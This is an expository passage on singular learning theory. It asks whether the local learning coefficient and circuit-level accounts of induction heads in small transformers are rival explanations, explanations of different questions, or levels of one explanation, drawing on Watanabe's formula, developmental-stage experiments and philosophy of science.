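A Bayesian learner ranks regions of weights by their free energy, which is minus the logarithm of a region's total weight in the learner's calculations. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Watanabe's formula gives its value when the number of samples n is large:

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the best point in the region, λ is the LLC there and the logarithm is natural. The remaining terms grow more slowly than log n or do not grow at all.

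Since n grows much faster than log n, differences in loss eventually outweigh differences in the LLC. With little data, however, a less accurate solution can win because its LLC is low. For example, suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but an LLC 50 higher. B's advantage in free energy is 0.01n and its disadvantage is 50 log n. The two are equal when

n = 5,000 log n,

which happens at about 54,500 samples.

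The switch is abrupt. If the leading terms are the only difference between the regions, the odds go from about 126 to 1 in favour of A at 54,000 samples to about 70 to 1 in favour of B at 55,000. The smaller terms can move the switch a little. If they added 10 to B's free energy, it would come about 1,100 samples later.

This suggests an explanation of the induction transition. A model that relies on common word sequences has a higher loss but might have a lower LLC. A model with an induction circuit has a lower loss, but its weights have to satisfy more constraints. A Bayesian learner would therefore favor the first solution until it had enough data to justify the second, and would then switch quickly. The explanation doesn't describe a route between the solutions, which a Bayesian learner doesn't need.

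The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning. It requires, among other things, that the samples are independent and that all the best solutions in a region make the same predictions. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable such conditions are for real data. The usual loss for language models also breaks the independence condition, because each passage supplies many overlapping training examples. Hoogland and colleagues tested how much this matters in their second transformer, the regression model, by replacing the usual loss with one that meets the condition. The estimates for the selected checkpoints stayed in the same order, although the value for the final checkpoint changed.

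### Reading plateaus as stage boundaries

The theorem applies to the training of real networks only by analogy. If a Bayesian learner stays in one region for a while and then jumps to another, the LLC of its preferred solution will stay flat between jumps and change abruptly at each one. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved rapidly from one way of encoding the input to another, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time. Lau and colleagues describe the result as the loss going down in steps while the LLC went up.

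Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with only brief pauses between them. They therefore look for plateaus, where the LLC curve is momentarily flat, and treat each one as a boundary between two stages of change. Elsewhere in machine learning, "plateau" usually means a long period in which the loss barely moves.

To find the boundaries, they smooth the curve and calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time. Peaks and troughs are easy to find because the slope passes through zero. Where the curve only slows down before rising again, they accept a boundary if the slope reaches a low point below a chosen threshold. The procedure needs no human judgement once the settings are fixed, but the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold and the use of logarithmic time. Changing the threshold might remove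 a boundary at a slowdown, but it wouldn't affect those at peaks and troughs.

Researchers have not settled whether gradient descent behaves enough like Bayesian learning to justify this method. Hoogland and colleagues used the analogy to choose where to divide the curve, but they could observe whether anything happened in the model at those points without relying on the analogy.

### The five stages of the language model

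The language model had two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs and 3,355,016 weights. It processed up to 1,024 tokens at a time and used a small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens of varied text, at a constant learning rate, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor. Estimating the LLC across the checkpoints took about 200 hours, though later runs with fewer chains took much less compute.

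The LLC curve divided training into five stages, which they call LM1 to LM5:

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
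| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Near the end of the stage, LM1's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, in the training data. The score was then only 0.3 nats above the best possible. By then the model could complete words such as "des/ire" and "mot/ion", where the slash separates tokens.

To see when position started to matter, they set the model's position information to zero at each checkpoint. This had a negligible effect until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, after which it made predictions worse. They also measured how well the model predicted the last token of 1,000 common sequences, compared with tokens at the same position in ordinary text. This score improved greatly during LM2 for sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Python" and "Supreme".

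The induction circuit in this model consisted of two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Both previous-token heads attended more to the previous token over LM3 and LM4. The induction heads' prefix-matching scores rose in LM4, as in-context learning improved. The model also improved on later appearances of "Dursley", as Olsson and colleagues' larger models had.

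These results show that the stages mark real changes, but the circuit forms across three of them, and the model also learns common sequences during the first. Hoogland and colleagues also calculated composition scores, which measure how much the keys of a second-layer head read from the same directions that a first-layer head writes to. The future induction heads began to connect with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before LM3, so the circuit had begun to form before it was visible in any attention pattern or prediction.

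The composition scores also help reconcile two results that appear to conflict. Muşat and colleagues proved that previous-token attention forms last in their simplified network, but in this model it rose before the prefix-matching scores did. A head can get a high prefix-matching score only when it has records of previous tokens to match against, so the score would not detect matching machinery that formed before those records. The early rise in composition suggests that some of it did, so the two results may well be compatible.

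Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages from the LLC curve and then searched for these changes. They don't claim to have found every important change, and LM5 could contain developments that none of their measures capture.

### The regression model and the repeat runs

The regression model was a much smaller transformer with MLPs and 51,717 weights. Each prompt contained up to eight input-output pairs that followed a random linear rule, with some noise. The model had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Since the rule changed with every prompt, the model could do well only by inferring the rule from the examples.

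Its LLC curve also gave five stages over 500,000 steps. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples. It then learned to use the examples, until step 40,000. Over the next two stages, until step 320,000, the LLC fell and many normalisation weights went to zero. The model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the final stage. The loss curve alone clearly showed the first two boundaries, so the LLC added only the later ones.

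Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with different starting weights and a different order of training data. All five runs of the regression model had the same five stages. All five runs of the language model had the same first four stages, but in three of them the fifth stage, LM5, split into further stages. The estimates are noisy late in training, and they draw no conclusion from these extra stages. The repeats make it unlikely that the main stages are accidents of one run, but they can't rule out a systematic bias in the estimator, because every run would share it.

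A single-layer language model trained in the same way provides a harder test. At step 900, just as in the two-layer model, it came closest to bigram statistics, started to use position and began to improve on common sequences. This was the first stage boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, because the one-layer model's LLC had already peaked around step 400 and then fallen. Similar changes in behaviour can therefore come with different LLC curves, so one cannot infer what a model has learned by counting its stages.

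### The comparison with curvature

Researchers have long measured the shape of the loss landscape with the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. If Hessian measures found the same stages, the LLC would add little. Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with two Hessian measures for the regression model. These were the largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction, and the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

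These measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries and did not move consistently with the LLC. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. Both then fell until about step 120,000, when curvature began to rise again. The steepest directions dominate both Hessian measures, so changes in the many directions where the loss is nearly flat can have little effect on them.

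This is good evidence that the LLC estimate measures more than the steepest curvature, at least in the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues report no such comparison for the language model, where it would have been more useful. In the regression experiment, the pull towards the starting weights was much weaker and nβ was higher, so a direction with loss w² contributes about 0.45 to the estimate, close to the correct 0.5. With the language model's settings, it contributes 0.15, so steepness could have affected the curve in which the induction stages appear much more.

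### Stages in which the LLC falls

Based on the two leading terms of its formula, the free energy explanation predicts that learning moves towards solutions with lower loss and higher LLC. More data can make a Bayesian learner switch to a new solution only if that solution has a lower loss and a higher LLC than the old one. If both were lower, the learner would have preferred the new solution from the beginning.

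But the LLC fell during LM3 and during two long stages of the regression model. The loss of normalisation weights may partly explain the fall in the regression model. For LM3, Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that interactions between heads may be involved. The one-layer model's LLC fell in a similar way between steps 400 and 900, also shortly before a bump in the loss. A one-layer model cannot form the induction circuit, so the circuit isn't necessary for such a fall.

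A lower LLC reduces free energy when the loss stays the same, so a general preference for degenerate solutions might explain these stages. Hoogland and colleagues raise this possibility but note that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the less degenerate solution to begin with. They suspect that some difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is responsible, and leave a full explanation open. The theory behind the stage boundaries therefore does not yet explain LM3, the stage in which the previous-token heads begin to form.

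## The view that the two accounts answer different questions

Circuit and geometric researchers seem to be asking different questions about the same stretch of training, so both can be right. The circuit account doesn't explain why training builds an induction circuit instead of another solution, and the geometric account doesn't explain what any attention head computes.

Kostić makes a general argument from the philosophy of science in *Topological Explanations*, a survey of explanations that appeal to the structure of networks. He argues that two explanations cannot compete if they explain different things. Whether this applies to induction depends on whether the geometric and circuit accounts do explain different things.

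### Splitting the transition into questions

A why-question usually contains an unstated contrast. Ross, in *Explanation in Biology*, gives the example of asking why a guinea pig has spots on its trunk. The question might mean why it has spots rather than a solid colour, why the spots are on its trunk rather than its legs, or why this guinea pig has them and another doesn't. Each version may have its own answer, and scientists who leave the contrast unstated can end up comparing explanations of different things.

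"Why did the transition happen?" is ambiguous in the same way. The table separates five questions and gives each account's answer.

| Question | Circuit account | Geometric account | Which claims to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the trained model continue "green door near green" with "door" and not with some common word? | A previous-token head and an induction head find the earlier "green" and copy what followed it | No answer | Circuit |
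| Why do these heads do the work and not others in the same layers? | No general answer | No answer | Neither |
| Why did the model learn this algorithm and not another with equal loss? | Describes the alternatives, but rarely ranks them | The algorithm with the lower LLC has the lower free energy | Mainly geometric |
| Why did the ability arrive suddenly and not gradually? | The parts are useful only together, so they first delay and then speed up one another | The preferred region of weights switches once there is enough data | **Both** |
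| Why did it arrive after common word sequences (n-grams) and not before? | Common sequences need fewer parts that have to be learned together | Common sequences may have a lower LLC, which wins when data are scarce | **Both** |

The strongest reason to think the two accounts answer different questions is that the LLC does not show what the heads do. It is one number for the whole model, and even an LLC estimated for a single head would not show which token the head attends to or what it copies.

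Neither account explains why particular heads take part. The geometric account can't, because swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's output unchanged. The swapped model therefore has the same loss and the same LLC, so the free energy formula doesn't distinguish between the two heads.

When two algorithms have equal loss, the geometric account can give a reason to expect one over the other, which the circuit account mostly can't. If the induction circuit and the position-based method that Olsson and colleagues glimpsed in GPT-2 had the same loss, the leading terms of the free energy formula would favour the one with the lower LLC by odds of n^d to 1, where n is the number of samples and d is the difference between the LLCs. With a million samples and a difference of 1, the odds would be a million to one. Testing this on induction would require estimating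 the LLC of both solutions in the same architecture. The circuit account can sometimes help explain which algorithm is learned too, by showing that training can't easily reach one of them from its starting point.

### Whether the geometric answers are explanations

This view requires both accounts to explain something about the transition. If the LLC only describes the transition, the circuit account is the only explanation of the two. Philosophers have argued about a very similar question in neuroscience, where some mathematical models describe the behaviour of a whole system and leave out its parts.

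In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) take the strictest position, that a model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism responsible for it. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. A model that fails this test may still describe or predict the phenomenon well. Kaplan says elsewhere that a model can pass even if only some of its variables map onto components, but he and Craver hold that more mechanistic detail makes a better explanation.

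The circuit account easily meets the requirement to describe parts and the causal relations between them. A previous-token head is a component, and researchers can clamp it to test what depends on it. The LLC doesn't correspond to any component. It summarises the loss at many nearby settings of the weights, nearly all of which the network never has. One could call the LLC a feature of the network's organisation, because it reflects how many constraints the weights satisfy, but the free energy formula doesn't describe causal relations between parts.

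The verdict is less obvious if the mechanism is the training process. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so the slope is plainly a cause of what the network learns, but the training program never calculates the LLC. The random choice of training batches adds noise to the weight updates, and the amount of low-loss space around the weights might affect where they end up. That is an empirical claim about gradient descent, however, and the definition of the LLC does not establish it.

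Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that Kaplan and Craver's requirement excludes good explanations. Her example is a class of neurons that fire slowly in response to a weak current and steadily faster as the current grows. Such neurons occur in crustaceans, in rats and throughout the mammalian cortex, and their molecular parts differ enormously. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that mathematical models of all these neurons can be reduced to the same equation:

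θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r.

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, θ′ is the rate at which it moves through the cycle, and r represents the input. If r is negative, θ comes to rest. If r is positive, θ keeps going round and the neuron fires repeatedly. Neither θ nor r stands for an ion channel. A mechanism can explain why one of these neurons behaves as it does, but Ross points out that why such different neurons all behave alike is a different question. She adds that the equation alone might only describe the behaviour, and that the explanation also needs the mathematical steps showing that the molecular details drop out.

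Ross's standard is a useful one for the LLC. The corresponding fact about transformers would be that networks with different weights go through the same stages, as all five of Hoogland and colleagues' language models did for the first four stages. For a Bayesian learner, Watanabe's theorem shows that most details don't matter, since the leading terms of a region's free energy depend only on its loss and LLC. There is no such theorem for gradient descent. The one-layer model is also a problem, because similar changes in behaviour came with a different LLC curve. So the LLC meets Ross's standard as an explanation of Bayesian learning, but not yet as an explanation of how transformers learn.

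### Explanations without mechanisms

Kostić and Khalifa argue in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms* that some explanations are entirely independent of mechanisms. They consider explanations that represent a system as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and set four requirements for such an explanation to be mechanistic. The nodes must stand for the parts or activities of a mechanism, the edges must stand for interactions between them, the organisation of these parts must be responsible for the phenomenon being explained, and the phenomenon must be at a higher level than the parts.

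An explanation of how efficiently signals travel through a worm's nervous system meets all four conditions. Kostić and Khalifa take their counterexample from work by Yusuke Adachi and colleagues on the macaque brain. Some pairs of areas in the macaque cortex have correlated activity despite having no direct nerve connection, and Adachi's team wanted to explain how much these pairs contribute to the overall pattern of correlation. In thousands of simulated random networks, those with the same frequency of connected triplets of areas as the macaque brain reproduced the contribution far better than those that matched the brain in other ways. According to Kostić and Khalifa, the model implies that changing the number of triplets would alter the result even if the changed triplets had no causal connection to the pairs in question. The explanation also uses a property of the whole network to explain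 the behaviour of its parts, and they conclude that it isn't mechanistic.

This conclusion does not directly apply to geometric explanations. Kostić and Khalifa use "topological" only for properties of graphs and set other branches of topology aside, and the LLC has no nodes or edges. In his survey, however, Kostić says that replacing the topological property in his scheme with a geometrical one would give a geometrical explanation. The scheme would then require that if the geometry had been different, the outcome would have been different too.

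Watanabe's formula supports such counterfactuals for a Bayesian learner. In the earlier example, if solution B's LLC had been 25 higher than solution A's instead of 50, the learner would have switched to B at about 25,000 samples instead of 54,500.

But a counterfactual of the right form may not be enough to explain something. Kostić and Khalifa discuss a study of epilepsy in which the average correlation between EEG electrodes fell in patients who responded well to a drug and rose in those who responded badly. One can say that if a patient's correlation had fallen, the patient would have done better. Craver would compare this to a barometer, which gives evidence of a coming storm without explaining it. Kostić and Khalifa suggest accepting the point and requiring that the network's nodes and edges stand for real parts and interactions.

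This condition can't be applied directly to the LLC, so the geometric account needs another way to distinguish an explanation of the transition from a mere indicator of it. An LLC curve that only changes at about the same time as the circuit forms could be either. Changing the geometry and observing the effect could help distinguish them, but changing the data or the architecture also changes which circuits can form.

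A looser connection between mathematics and mechanism may suit the LLC better. Philippe Huneman, whose account Kostić discusses, holds that a mathematical property can explain a system's behavior by constraining every mechanism the system might have. For example, a network in which most links are local and a few are long-range keeps working when random nodes are removed. An ecosystem with this structure will tend to survive random extinctions, whichever species eat which. Similarly, the free energy theorem constrains any Bayesian learner that meets the theorem's conditions, whatever the learner's weights compute. On this view, the landscape would limit where learning can settle, and the circuit account would describe what the network does once it settles there.

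Kostić objects that Huneman's version requires us to ask what would happen if a mathematical theorem were false. He prefers to ask what would happen if the ecosystem had a different structure. Kostić's version is also more useful for neural networks, because researchers can change a loss landscape but not Watanabe's theorem.

Calling such explanations "non-causal" doesn't settle much either. Ross (2020), in *Distinguishing topological and causal explanation*, describes cases where the explanatory structure is itself causal. In one part of the immune system, many incoming signals pass through a single type of T cell before they spread out again, so an attack on those cells shuts the whole system down. The shape of the network explains its fragility, but the links in it are causes and effects. The geometric account is also mixed, in that it combines mathematical and empirical claims. Mathematicians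 can derive the relation between loss, LLC and free energy, but only experiments can show whether gradient descent favours regions of low free energy.

Some mechanists would give the geometric account the more modest role of helping to discover mechanisms. *Moving parts* (2015), which defends the alliance between dynamical and mechanistic modelling, argues that models of a system's dynamics are valuable partly for this purpose. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC this way when they found the stage boundaries first and then searched the model for changes. Researchers can do this complementary work without settling whether the LLC explains anything.

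### The example of cell fate

Developmental biologists already use both landscapes and mechanisms to explain how cells develop. In the 1940s Conrad Waddington compared a developing cell to a ball rolling through branching valleys, each leading to a different cell type. Biologists have since worked out many of the gene networks involved, in which genes and signals switch one another on and off. Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, note that even an elementary step in development may involve ten genes, so a model that represents each gene has many unmeasured parameters. They show that a broad class of such models can be treated as motion down a landscape with only a few variables, but in this description "the explicit connection of variables to genes is lost".

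Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*, built a landscape of this kind from data. They exposed mouse stem cells to 23 different regimes of chemical signals, used marker proteins to identify the cells' types at seven points in time, and fitted a landscape to the proportions of each type. The fitted landscape accurately predicted the outcomes of further experiments. It also contained two different kinds of decision:

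- In a binary choice, the starting valley lies between two others. A signal removes one of the ridges, and all the cells roll the same way.
- In a binary flip, the starting valley has a single exit, and a signal can switch the exit from one destination to the other. When the landscape is close to switching, random noise sends some cells each way.

The landscape therefore explains why one decision is all-or-nothing while the other divides the population. To work out which gene to delete, a biologist needs the gene network instead. Sáez, Briscoe and Rand (2022), in *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, present landscape models as a complement to network models and describe the idea that genes and the signals controlling them create the landscape.

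The comparison is less favorable to the LLC. Rand and colleagues show that the heights of a landscape are not enough to predict where a cell will go. In two systems with the same heights, cells leaving the same valley can end up in different places, so the model must also include the routes over the saddles, or passes, between valleys. *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) recommends working directly with the direction of motion at each point, whether or not a landscape exists that would produce it. The LLC is one number for one place, so it contains far less information than a map of heights and none about the passes.

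Neural networks are an easier case than biology in one respect. Biologists have to construct the landscape, whereas a neural network's loss is an explicit function, and gradient descent moves downhill on it by design. The loss landscape therefore shapes learning, but the LLC may not capture the features of the landscape that matter for the transition.

### Where both accounts answer the same question

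The argument that the two accounts explain different things doesn't work for abruptness. Both try to explain why induction appeared over a short stretch of training rather than gradually, and they give different reasons. In the circuit account, the delay depends on how weak the parts are at the start and how many must develop together. In the free energy account, the delay depends on the amount of data and on the differences in loss and LLC between the two solutions, but not on the starting weights.

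The toy circuit took 4.6 units of time to get halfway with two parts to learn, and 0.68 with one. If it needs a third part that also starts at 0.01, so that the loss is ½(1 − abc)², it takes about 99. Yet the final loss is zero in all three cases, and the LLC of the finished solution is always 1/2 because the loss rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in any others. A Bayesian learner would move to the solution after very little data in every case, so the loss and the LLC of the solution can't explain why one circuit takes more than a hundred times as long as another.

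Geometry in a broader sense can explain the delay, because the loss slopes very gently near the starting point, and more gently when more parts have to develop together. But this slope is a feature of the path training takes, which the LLC of the solution it reaches doesn't measure. The slope is gentle because each part is nearly useless without the others, so this explanation is also hard to separate from the circuit one. Whether one of them is then redundant is a question for those who think the accounts compete.

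Someone who favours a division of labour could split the question again. The free energy formula describes how a Bayesian learner's preference changes as samples accumulate, while the clamping experiments examine how gradient descent changes the weights step by step. These are different things to explain, but the transition in question happened under gradient descent. The formula explains that transition only if gradient descent follows the Bayesian preference, as it does in Chen and colleagues' small autoencoders, and in that case both accounts explain the same event.

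Even if the two accounts answer the same question, they can both be right, because a transition can have more than one cause. Researchers could try to measure the contributions separately by starting training with the future parts of the circuit already strengthened. If the data and architecture were unchanged, the loss landscape would stay the same. The circuit account predicts that induction would then arrive earlier, while the free energy comparison gives no reason to expect any change.

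The order of learning is harder to use as a test, because both accounts predict that the model will learn common word sequences before induction. The free energy explanation does not yet explain why the LLC falls during LM3. The circuit explanation that induction comes later simply because it needs more parts does not easily explain why the induction heads had begun to connect while the model was still learning common sequences.

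## The view that the two accounts are levels of one explanation

Both accounts are meant to explain why induction appears suddenly, so they can't be fully reconciled by giving each its own question. They could still both be right if they gave the same explanation at different levels of detail. For example, we can explain why a sealed can burst in a fire by saying that the pressure rose, or by describing how gas molecules hit the walls harder and more often. These explanations don't compete, because the pressure is the combined effect of the impacts. If the LLC were related to the circuit as pressure is to molecules, the two accounts would likewise give the same explanation of the transition.

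### Three senses of "level"

Scientists use the word "level" in at least three ways, and only one of them fits the LLC reasonably well.

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding any information-processing system requires three levels of analysis: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and how its physical parts carry them out. In induction, the model predicts the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, because text repeats itself. It does this by recording previous tokens, finding a match and copying, and particular heads and weights carry out these steps. The circuit account covers at least the second and third levels, but the LLC belongs to none of them. It doesn't describe the steps or identify the weights that carry them out, since networks with different weights can have the same LLC. It doesn't describe what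 a network computes either, because two settings of the weights can compute the same function and have different LLCs. For example, a model with weights a and b whose output is ab² outputs zero if either weight is zero. If zero is the right answer, the LLC is 1/2 at a = 0, b = 1 and 1/4 at a = 1, b = 0.

In biology, a heart is at a higher level than its valves because the valves are parts of it. This sense of level doesn't distinguish the two accounts. Researchers usually estimate the LLC for a whole model and explain circuits in terms of heads, but a single head also has an LLC. The LLCs of the parts also don't generally add up to the LLC of the whole. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. The output stays at 1 if either weight alone changes, even to zero, much as one attention head can back up another. Each weight on its own therefore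 has an LLC of zero, but the pair has an LLC of 1/2.

In the remaining sense of "level", illustrated by the can in the fire, a finer description determines a coarser one, and many fine states share the same coarse description. The local learning coefficient (LLC) meets both conditions. The architecture, weights and data together determine the loss near a solution, which determines the LLC, and networks with quite different circuits can have the same LLC.

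However, a circuit diagram is also a coarse description, because it leaves out most of the weights. The fine description is the whole network and its data. Someone who knew only that a model had a previous-token head and an induction head could not calculate its LLC, which also depends on all the word sequences the model has memorised. The circuit and the LLC could therefore be separate summaries of one network, as pressure and chemical composition are of a gas. To show that they are levels of one explanation, someone would have to derive facts about the geometry from the circuit, or the other way round.

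### A correspondence between four kinds of structure

Researchers at Timaeus and the University of Melbourne have a programme for doing this. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* proposes a correspondence between four kinds of structure, all of which appear in the induction transition:

| Kind of structure | Example from induction |
|---|---|
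| Patterns in the data | Text in which A B ... A is usually followed by B |
| Geometry of the loss | The LLC near the model's weights |
| The course of learning | The stages LM1 to LM5 |
| Computation in the model | The previous-token heads and induction heads |

The paper compares this proposal to famous correspondences in mathematics, physics and computer science. One of them, which the logician William Howard described, translates exactly between proofs in certain logical systems and computer programs, so a theorem about proofs is also a theorem about programs. For neural networks, the paper claims only to begin establishing such a correspondence in two-layer transformers. Its evidence is that measured features of the four kinds of structure are correlated.

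Timaeus describes a one-way chain from data to landscape to learning to algorithms, which differs from a two-way correspondence. Even if every link held, two different algorithms might have the same geometry, and researchers then couldn't infer the algorithm from the geometry. Yet in its plans for 2025, Timaeus hoped that, in the most ambitious case, researchers could read features such as recursion and error correction directly from the geometry. That would require something much closer to Howard's correspondence.

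Researchers have proved the link from landscape to learning only for Bayesian learners. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the neighbourhood of the weights at each point in training as if it were one of the solutions a Bayesian learner compares. This gives researchers something to measure, but it doesn't show that gradient descent selects between neighbourhoods as a Bayesian learner would. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

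There has been more progress on the link between geometry and algorithms, though mostly for simple computing machines instead of neural networks.

### Programs as points in a landscape

An ordinary program has no loss landscape, because there is nothing halfway between two programs that differ by one symbol. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) embedded programs in a continuous space so that singular learning theory would apply to them. The idea came partly from physics. When a program is stored in a magnetic memory, the magnet keeps shifting between many similar microscopic states that the computer reads as the same code. Physicists call such a family of states a phase. The paper proposed treating a program as a phase too, with the loss playing the role of energy. The "levels" in this account are coarser and finer descriptions of the same system.

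Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, derive facts about the geometry from facts about how a program works. Their programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of symbol and internal state, and specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. A second machine runs the program by looking up its rules, with some chance of misreading an entry each time. The probabilities of the possible misreadings are the coordinates of the landscape, and the original program is the point where they are all zero.

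Suppose that d kinds of misreading can occur and that the program still gives the right answer whenever there are at most C of them in a run. Murfet and Troiani prove that the LLC is then at most

d / (2(C + 1)).

This follows from a volume argument. A wrong answer needs at least C + 1 misreadings. If each misreading has probability at most r, the probability of a wrong answer is at most a constant times r^(C+1). In this set-up the loss grows as the square of that probability, so it is at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)). The loss is therefore below ε whenever r is below a constant times ε^(1/(2(C+1))). The region where all d probabilities are this small has a volume proportional to r^d, which is proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))). The low-loss volume shrinks no faster than this as ε falls, so the LLC is at most d/(2(C+1)).

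Their worked example is a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. The program's table allows 30 kinds of misreading, and 24 of these never cause a wrong answer on their own. With only those 24 allowed, C is 1 and the bound is 6, half of what it would be without error correction. When all 30 are allowed, the loss curves upwards in only four independent directions. One of them corresponds to misreading the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state after it finds an A, which can clearly make the answer wrong.

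Different kinds of program structure affect the geometry differently. For example, if a program uses separate rules for two types of input, a misreading in one set of rules can't affect the answers that depend on the other. Murfet and Troiani show that the second derivatives that pair a rule from one set with a rule from the other must therefore be zero. This pattern appears in the table of second derivatives but not in the LLC, which is a single number, so the geometry as a whole contains much more information about the program than the LLC does.

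Murfet and Troiani's position, which they call structural Bayesianism, holds that Bayesian model selection depends on how a model computes its predictions as well as on how good they are. The free energy formula supports this because, if two programs always give the same answers, it favours the one with the lower LLC. If error correction lowers the LLC, a Bayesian learner with enough data will tend to favour programs that correct errors, even though it never checks for error correction.

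However, the bound applies only to a chosen set of misreadings. If every misreading is possible, a mistake in the final step can always spoil the answer, because no steps are left to repair it. For this reason, Murfet and Troiani make no claim about the LLC over the full set. A low LLC also doesn't prove error correction, because rules that the program never uses lower the LLC too.

The geometry also depends on how the second machine runs the program. Murfet and Troiani imagine a machine that recognises part of a program and uses a result from a built-in table instead of running that part. The structure inside the skipped part then has no effect on the geometry. They add that most ways of making programs continuous would give no precise relation between structure and geometry, and that they built theirs to have one.

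A transformer's architecture determines how the network uses its weights, so researchers can't choose a more convenient arrangement. Nobody designed transformers so that a small change in the weights would correspond to one mistake in a circuit's steps. The theorem is good evidence that geometry and mechanism can be levels of one explanation in some systems, but it doesn't show that this is true of a network trained on text.

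### The map from weights to predictions

Ji and colleagues prove a less specific result that does apply to transformers. They show that the geometry of a component and the effects of small interventions on it both follow from the same map from the component's weights to the model's predictions.

Let u be a small change to the weights of an attention head in a trained model. The change shifts the model's log-odds, the logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities of different next tokens. Let G(u) be the list of these shifts over all inputs. Ji and colleagues define the loss K(u) as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original model's, which measures how much they differ. K is never negative and is zero when u is zero, so every checkpoint is a minimum of K. This avoids the problem that checkpoints in the middle of training aren't minima of the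 ordinary loss.

For small changes, G(u) is approximately Ju, where J is a table of first derivatives. Each column of J belongs to one weight and each row to one prediction, and the entry is the rate at which that weight moves that prediction. K grows with the square of the shifts:

K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu, where F = JᵀΣJ.

Here uᵀ and Jᵀ are the transposes of u and J, and Σ depends only on the model's output probabilities. F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's predictions.

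Suppose a component has two weights and the model makes a single yes-or-no prediction at even odds. Changing the weights by u and v shifts the log-odds by u + v. Then J is the row (1, 1), Σ is 1/4, and K is approximately (u + v)²/8. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.005 nats, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the loss at zero.

J also determines the effect of a small intervention. Changing a head's weights affects the rest of the network only through the head's output. If a researcher instead leaves the weights alone and replaces the head's output, at every position, with what the altered head would have produced, all the later components receive the same inputs as in the altered model, so the predictions shift in exactly the same way. For small changes, J determines those shifts.

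This covers only interventions that a single change of weights could produce on all inputs at once. It may not hold for ablation, which is often too large a change for first derivatives to describe.

To get the LLC, consider the rank of J, which is the number of independent ways in which the component's weights can move the predictions. Suppose that the rank is r, and that it stays r at all nearby settings of the weights. A standard theorem then allows new coordinates in which G depends on only r of them, s₁ to s_r, and K lies between two constant multiples of

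s₁² + s₂² + ... + s_r².

The loss therefore rises quadratically in r directions and is flat in the others, so the LLC is r/2. In the example with two weights, the rank is 1 and the LLC is 1/2.

This works only if the rank stays constant. If a weight x shifts the log-odds by x², the first derivative is zero at x = 0, so the rank is 0 there but 1 at any nearby point. The loss grows as x⁴, so the LLC is 1/4 rather than the 0 you would get from the rank at x = 0.

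This derivation is the clearest support for the levels view in an actual transformer, because it shows what the two accounts share. It also shows how much each summary leaves out. The entries of J describe which weights affect which predictions, which is close to what a circuit researcher wants to know, but the LLC depends only on the rank of J, not on the size of the effects. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a number with mean sθ and variance 1, where the trained value of θ is 1. The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2 nats, which is 0.005 if s is 0.1 and 50 if s is 10. The Fisher information is s², so it reflects this difference.

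The shared map doesn't by itself explain anything about training. The relation between J, F and small interventions holds at every checkpoint, including the untrained network, so it would be true whether or not geometry influenced what the network learned. K also leaves out the real next tokens in the text, so it contains no information about which changes would improve the model. Ji and colleagues investigated the separate question of how closely geometry and causal effects correspond in practice, using Pythia-1B.

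### A landscape of attention patterns

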